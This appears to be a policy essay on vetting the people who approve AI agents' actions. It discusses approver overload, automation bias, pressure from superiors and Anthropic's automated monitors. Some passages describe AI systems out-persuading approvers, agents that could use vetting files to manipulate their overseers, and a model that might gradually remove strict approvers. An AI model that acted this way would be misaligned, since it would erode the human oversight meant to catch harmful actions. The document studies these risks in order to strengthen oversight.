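The government adopted the ranking but went somewhat further on personnel. An executive order in 2010 called for a top tier of pathogens, and rules in 2012 placed anthrax and others in it. Laboratories that hold these pathogens must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Each laboratory designs its own program, while the FBI continues to check records that laboratories can't access.

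This division of labor could suit AI companies. The government would look for criminal records, false identities and foreign intelligence ties, and the company would judge whether someone was careful, rested and competent. The tiers would also be fairly easy to adopt, since a company could apply the strictest rules only to critical posts.

Laboratories are an imperfect comparison because they can list their dangerous pathogens and lock them in a freezer. An approver's power depends on which systems an agent can reach, and an administrator can change that in an afternoon. The board's main objection in 2009 also still applies, so the 2012 rules are a model for how to organize vetting but offer little evidence that it works.

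### A statutory program

Companies can't rely on government security clearances to vet their approvers, because most people who approve an AI system's actions never see classified documents. A developer with classified government contracts could have some staff cleared for that work, but extending such checks to all its critical posts would probably require a new law.

The strongest reason for such a law is that some useful measures require government authority. Congress could let the FBI check approvers' fingerprints and make it a crime to lie on the questionnaire. It could also override conflicting state rules. California, for example, requires employers who commission an investigator's report on someone to tell that person what it will cover and let them get a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't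 want to show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. The government could keep the assessment and send the company only a recommendation.

Under that solution, Paul could lose his post over a secret report that confuses him with another man of the same name, and he couldn't point out the mistake. The National Research Council committee's concern for people who failed the FBI's laboratory checks applies here too. A law that overrode the right to a copy should at least give Paul a summary and an appeal to someone independent who can read the whole report.

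Competition is another argument for a legal requirement. A company that vets its staff thoroughly pays the full cost and may lose good engineers to a rival that vets less, while the public gets much of the benefit. Gekker and colleagues make this point about security spending in general. If every developer had to run the same checks, an engineer who disliked them would have fewer places to go, although he could still move abroad or to a firm outside the scheme.

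Opponents can reply that the government might not be able to do the vetting. Its clearance system already has a growing backlog of unresolved alerts and a computer project years behind schedule. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures don't support bringing outside experts into government quickly during a crisis. If an approver waits months for a clearance decision, a newer system may already have replaced the one she was supposed to supervise.

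Security experts also don't seem to regard vetting as the most urgent need. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and didn't reach the top ten for importance. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and several of the people who ran the exercise work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research, put off talented recruits and leave a company dependent on a few cleared individuals.

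Political misuse is a greater danger. Presidents have already used clearances against their opponents. If approvers needed federal certification, an administration could pressure a company by decertifying the people who must approve its product releases, or by refusing to certify a safety officer who kept saying no. The June 2026 order against Anthropic may have had a good security reason, but it shows how quickly one agency's decision can disrupt a developer's work.

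Congress could choose something less than a full federal program. RAND researchers outline four ways to enforce AI security: government standards for high-risk developers, government approval of developers that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with government help. The White House memorandum is closest to the last of these. An industry consortium could set common rules, which would reduce the competitive problem, but it couldn't get access to FBI files or exempt its members from employment law.

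A narrow law modeled on the laboratory rules looks more defensible than copying the nuclear program or relying only on voluntary vetting. It would cover only critical posts, including those at utilities and other firms that use AI agents. The FBI would verify identity and check records, companies would make the remaining judgments, and anyone refused would be told why and given an independent appeal. Whether even this law would justify the burden depends on which of the approvers' likely failures it could prevent.

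The law would also have to settle who certifies the chief executive. In most companies, everyone who might judge the chief executive unfit to approve a release works for that person. A board committee could make that judgment, unless the chief executive controls the board, as some founders do through their shares. An outside official would be more independent but would hold a veto over the head of a private company.

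## Whether vetting would stop the ways human approvers fail

Vetting can keep an unsuitable person out of an approver's post. But a sober, solvent and loyal approver can still let a harmful action through because she has four seconds to read it, because the AI system's explanation convinced her, or because her boss told her to.

### Matching each failure to a screen

| Failure | What vetting might notice | What else would help |
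|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Drinking, drug use, exhaustion, illness | Limits on working hours |
| Bribery | Debts, unexplained wealth | A second approver |
| Coercion | Relatives or secrets that give an outsider leverage | A safe way to report a threat |
| Malice | A past offense or an open grievance, if there is one | A second approver; technical limits |
| Overload | Nothing | Fewer requests |
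| Automation bias | Little that experiments have confirmed | Practice on planted bad requests |
| Persuasion by the AI system | Perhaps ignorance of the subject | Evidence that doesn't come from the AI system |
| Lack of understanding | Missing qualifications | A test on the system in question |
| Obedience to a superior | Nothing | Someone outside the chain of command who hears refusals |

Governments designed vetting to guard against impairment, bribery, coercion and malice. It should work about as well on approvers as on missile crews, fairly well against impairment and badly against malice.

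Bribery may be harder to catch among approvers than among spies. A spy has to copy documents and hand them to someone, and has no good explanation if anyone finds them in his bag. An approver only has to click "allow" once, and if the action causes a disaster, she can say she was rushed and missed the problem. If her colleagues miss things every week, investigators may well believe her. A company that fixes careless approval therefore also makes bribery easier to detect.

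### How many seconds an approver has

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analyzed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites these figures from Anthropic's September post.

If Anthropic had asked 1,000 people to approve every decision, and each had worked about 160 hours that month, they would have had a little over half a second for each of the billion decisions. To spend a full minute on each, the company would have needed about 104,000 approvers, roughly as many people as the whole nuclear program covered in 1983.

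Anthropic uses software instead. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a human, so one person working a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each.

A reviewer's character and skill can affect a decision made in 48 minutes, but not one made in half a second. She has the extra time because software selects what she reads, so she never sees a harmful action that the software missed. The person who sets the software's thresholds may therefore hold a more dangerous post than the reviewer who reads the 50 transcripts, and a company that vetted only the reviewer would leave that person unvetted.

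Few firms run agents on this scale, but ordinary reviewers are already struggling. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

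| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the workload grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number he approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the AI-written code was good, or the automated reviewers caught the errors. But this measure would miss flaws that nobody had discovered yet, which are the kind a human approver of dangerous actions is there to find. The evidence also comes from a single, unusually enthusiastic company.

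*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar trouble elsewhere, including fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Respondents to its survey who used AI to help with reviews were no less likely to report difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has abandoned human review and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to the software blog Hyrax, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent.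 They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the automated check, so someone independent should repeat the test. But the two-thirds decline within a session is hard to explain by the kind of people who took part, because people's honesty and loyalty don't fall that much in so short a time.

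Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of plans. They may have more to disagree with in a plan, but the contrast suggests that people judge better when an agent asks them a few large questions instead of many small ones. Agents are already moving that way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes. Longer stretches of work leave the approver with fewer decisions, but each decision covers far more work.

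### Does any trait predict who resists automation bias?

If some people reliably resisted automation bias, a company could test for whatever made them different. The evidence for such a trait is thin.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, labeled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

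In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Being a cadet was the only thing that predicted resistance to bad advice. Beliefs about AI, experience with it, accuracy in the practice rounds, age and sex had no statistically significant effect. This is discouraging for anyone designing a screening test, because being a cadet is not a trait. West Point may have trained its cadets to resist bad advice, or it may have admitted people who already did. The groups also took the test in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. And the public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, compared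 with 77 percent for the cadets. Each round had two possible answers, so many members of the public may have been guessing or not trying.

But the cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, in about 44 percent of trials. An approver who did that would block many harmless actions, and her employer would soon look for a way to bypass her.

Other studies do find some individual differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Those with more favorable attitudes toward AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. That conflicts with Kahn and colleagues' finding, but their much smaller sample could have missed a modest effect. People also corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and an employer can reduce that effort without vetting anyone.

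Inexperience seems to matter too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reviews evidence that people new to a task rely too much on automated advice, and that less confident people seek more of it. Findings on time pressure are conflicting. Inexperience is at least easy to check for, but it is a matter of competence and goes away with practice.

Much of this research may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected studies that looked for automation bias; nine reported it and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for companies that employ skilled approvers, but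 the reviewers He and colleagues studied were also professionals doing their real job, and they still approved more and more changes without comment.

A better AI system can make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An approver who handled 200 decisions a day from agents like Anthropic's would see, about once every 235 working days (47,000/200), one that the monitor would have blocked. It is doubtful that any personality test could identify someone who would still read carefully after roughly a year without a request that deserved a refusal.

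### Persuasion by the AI system

An approver often has to rely on the AI system's own account of the action it proposes. If that account makes a harmful action seem justified, she may approve the action even after reading carefully.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive these systems are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint released in June 2026 and since revised. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

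AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points on average, compared with an unrelated chat. The debaters raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Coaching them with the AI system that had beaten them made no significant difference. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. An AI system raised donations by 21 percent of the bonus, compared with 7 percent for the fundraisers.

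The researchers checked 14 characteristics of the listeners and found that two changed the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, and slightly larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). The first difference may arise partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

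Neither result shows who resists AI persuasion, because a listener would show no AI advantage either if nobody could move them or if the AI system and the debater each moved them by 20 points. Still, AI systems had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so a company has no obvious group of immune people to recruit. The result on knowledge is a weak reason to choose approvers who understand the subject.

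The approver's situation differs from the experiment in ways that could help her. She has a duty to be suspicious, she knows she is dealing with an AI system, and she can often look at the evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but this would do little to protect her, because an approval takes only a moment and she may not be able to take it back.

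The experiment suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on choosing the right people, which is to limit how much an AI system can say and how quickly. The AI systems seemed to win by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false ones. When the researchers held an AI system to a human's pace, with messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

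A company could limit its agents' explanations in the same way, though not for every request. A 92-second delay on each of 200 requests would take more than five hours of the approver's day. A short explanation may also leave out the fact she needs. For the few most dangerous actions, the company would do better to give her evidence from a source the AI system can't influence, such as a test run by another team, and enough time to study it.

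### When a superior wants the action approved

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model before a competitor does, and the tester who must sign off knows it failed a safety test. The tester has no debts, drinks little and has never broken a rule. Vetting would find nothing wrong with him, but he might still approve the release because he trusts the chief executive or fears for his job.

The nuclear program offers little help because it needs launch officers to obey valid orders, whereas an approver is useful only if she will sometimes refuse them. A company that selected for loyalty to its leadership, or removed people with a history of arguing with their managers, would make this failure more likely.

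A second approver helps only if no one person can pressure both approvers. If the tester and his colleague both report to the head of product, the head of product may be able to get both signatures with one phone call. The second approver should have a different manager, and a refusal should go automatically to a board committee, so that only people who have seen the reasons for it can overrule it.

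### What carries over from the nuclear program

The rule that commanders must keep the number of certified posts to a minimum is worth copying first. If a company also requires human decisions on fewer requests, each approver gets more time for each one.

Observation by colleagues would work in part for approvers at companies. A manager who works beside an approver can notice that she is exhausted or smells of alcohol, but may miss this if they meet only on video calls. Companies also have evidence that missile squadrons mostly lack, because software records every approval. If an engineer who normally takes two minutes per request starts approving ten a minute, her manager can find out the same day. Monitoring works poorly where everyone approves ten a minute. Colleagues who all approve requests without reading them have little reason to report one another, like the officers at Malmstrom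 who shared exam answers.

Temporary removal without blame should work better in a company than in the air force, because many approvers have other work they can do in the meantime. An engineer, for example, can write code. If people are often taken off approvals for things like a new baby or a bad cold, they will have less reason to hide serious problems.

The air force checks people again after long absences, and a company could recheck an approver when she returns from leave or tells her manager about a divorce or a death in the family. It should also reassess her when the AI system changes. A technician's knowledge of a warhead may stay useful for years, but an approver may not know how a new version of an agent fails even if she understood the old one.

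Other parts of the program don't suit approvers. Most of its medical disclosures would be illegal for a private employer to require. Its standard of technical proficiency depends on an instructor who can teach the correct procedure and watch the technician follow it, but an approver's hardest decisions are about requests that no one has seen before. The program also relies on one commander's judgment, which is a poor model for approvers because their boss may be the person who most needs checking.

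### Compliant approvers and powerful certifiers

An AI company that copied the nuclear program's demand for a positive attitude might hire the approvers least likely to stop its AI systems. In the experiment with 2,784 people, those who liked AI more corrected fewer of its mistakes.

A defender of the rule could reply that people who despise AI might also be bad approvers, because they would refuse everything or stop caring. Enthusiasts can also be cautious. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the public was and more worried about its dangers, and they followed bad advice less often. This is a fair defense of hiring enthusiasts but not of screening for enthusiasm, because a company can directly test whether an approver stops harmful actions and lets harmless ones through.

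Removing the word "attitude" from the rules wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a manager annoyed by frequent refusals can still call the approver slow or difficult to work with. The company should therefore compare the past refusal rates of the approvers it removes with those of the approvers it keeps. If the removed approvers refused far more often but were wrong no more often, the company is selecting for compliance.

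A related objection is that whoever certifies approvers gains power over them. The certifier could get around someone who kept saying no without dismissing her, by suspending her during the week of a release. Suspension is attractive because it requires no finding of fault, but that also makes it easy to abuse. The certifier could also decline to explain it, citing her medical privacy.

Managers can already move an inconvenient approver to other work, but certification would give them a respectable reason for doing so. Colleagues who would protest if a safety tester lost his job for refusing approval might accept it if they were told he was unwell. Governments have used security clearances against their critics in much the same way.

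Some safeguards would make this harder. The certifier should have no stake in whether a product ships. If he suspends an approver, her refusals should stand until someone equally independent reviews them, so that he gains nothing from the suspension. An outside reviewer could examine every suspension that comes within a month of a refusal. None of this would stop a certifier from keeping unfit approvers who always say yes, so the reviewer should also examine a random sample of the approvers who stay.

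### When AI tools do the vetting

A company that runs thousands of agents will be tempted to have them vet its approvers, because the agents could cheaply read questionnaires, search public records and watch approval logs. But if the approvers oversee those same agents, the agents can influence who oversees them.

This could happen without the system planning it. Suppose developers train a model to help projects finish on time, and it learns to rate people who cause delays as unreliable. A company that uses the model starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient approvers. Each year the company follows the model's advice and removes 10 percent of the strict ones and 5 percent of the lenient ones, and half of the replacements are strict. The strict share would fall from 50 percent to about 45 percent in five years, and eventually to a third. Each removal might look reasonable. The share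 would fall faster if the model also helped choose the replacements.

Vetting files would also be useful to an AI agent trying to persuade its approvers, since they describe people's debts, fears and family troubles. It is unclear how much they would help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects. Even if the files would help only a little, a company should keep agents from reading them, because that access does nothing to improve the approvers' oversight.

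Automated record checks already help with clearances, so banning all software from vetting would be excessive. A safer rule would let software find records but leave a person to decide what they mean, and would keep the model under oversight out of the process entirely. Using another developer's model would help somewhat, though two models trained on similar data may share the same bias. The company can test a tool for bias by giving it pairs of invented files that differ only in how often the person refused requests. If the frequent refusers get worse ratings, the tool is unfit for vetting.

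### What a trial would measure

A company could test much of this by planting fake requests for harmful actions, which the system would never carry out. The company would tell approvers that some requests are fake, but not which ones.

The company would assign approvers at random to four groups. One would get ordinary hiring checks, one would get vetting and monitoring modeled on the nuclear program, one would get fewer requests and shorter explanations, and one would get both the vetting and the lighter workload. Researchers would mainly measure the share of planted requests each group stopped and the share of harmless requests it refused. They would also record how performance changed over a shift, how many people reported being unfit to work, and how many quit or declined to take part because of the vetting.

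The planted requests could imitate different failures. In some, the AI system would argue hard for the action. In others, a senior manager would endorse the action, or the request would arrive after 50 routine ones. If a lighter workload helped with all of these and vetting didn't help with any, the company would know to spend its money on reducing approvers' workload.

Such a trial needn't be very large. With 100 approvers in each group and 20 planted requests for each approver, researchers would very probably detect a 10-point difference between two groups in the share of planted requests they stopped, even if individual skill typically varied by 15 points around the average.

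Planted requests can also identify weak approvers. Suppose a good approver stops 80 percent of them and a weak one stops 50 percent, and the company retrains anyone who stops fewer than 13 out of 20. It would retrain about 87 percent of the weak approvers and 3 percent of the good ones. If a quarter of the approvers were weak, about nine in ten of those retrained would be weak.

The trial could show whether the traits that vetters examine predict how well people do the job, which research on clearances has never settled. Unlike a clearance agency, a company could safely admit people regardless of their scores, provided that a second approver also checked every real request. It would record each person's attitude to AI, personality, finances and experience at the start, and see months later which of these had predicted who stopped the planted requests. The trial could not show whether vetting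 prevents betrayal, because 400 approvers might include two betrayers or none.
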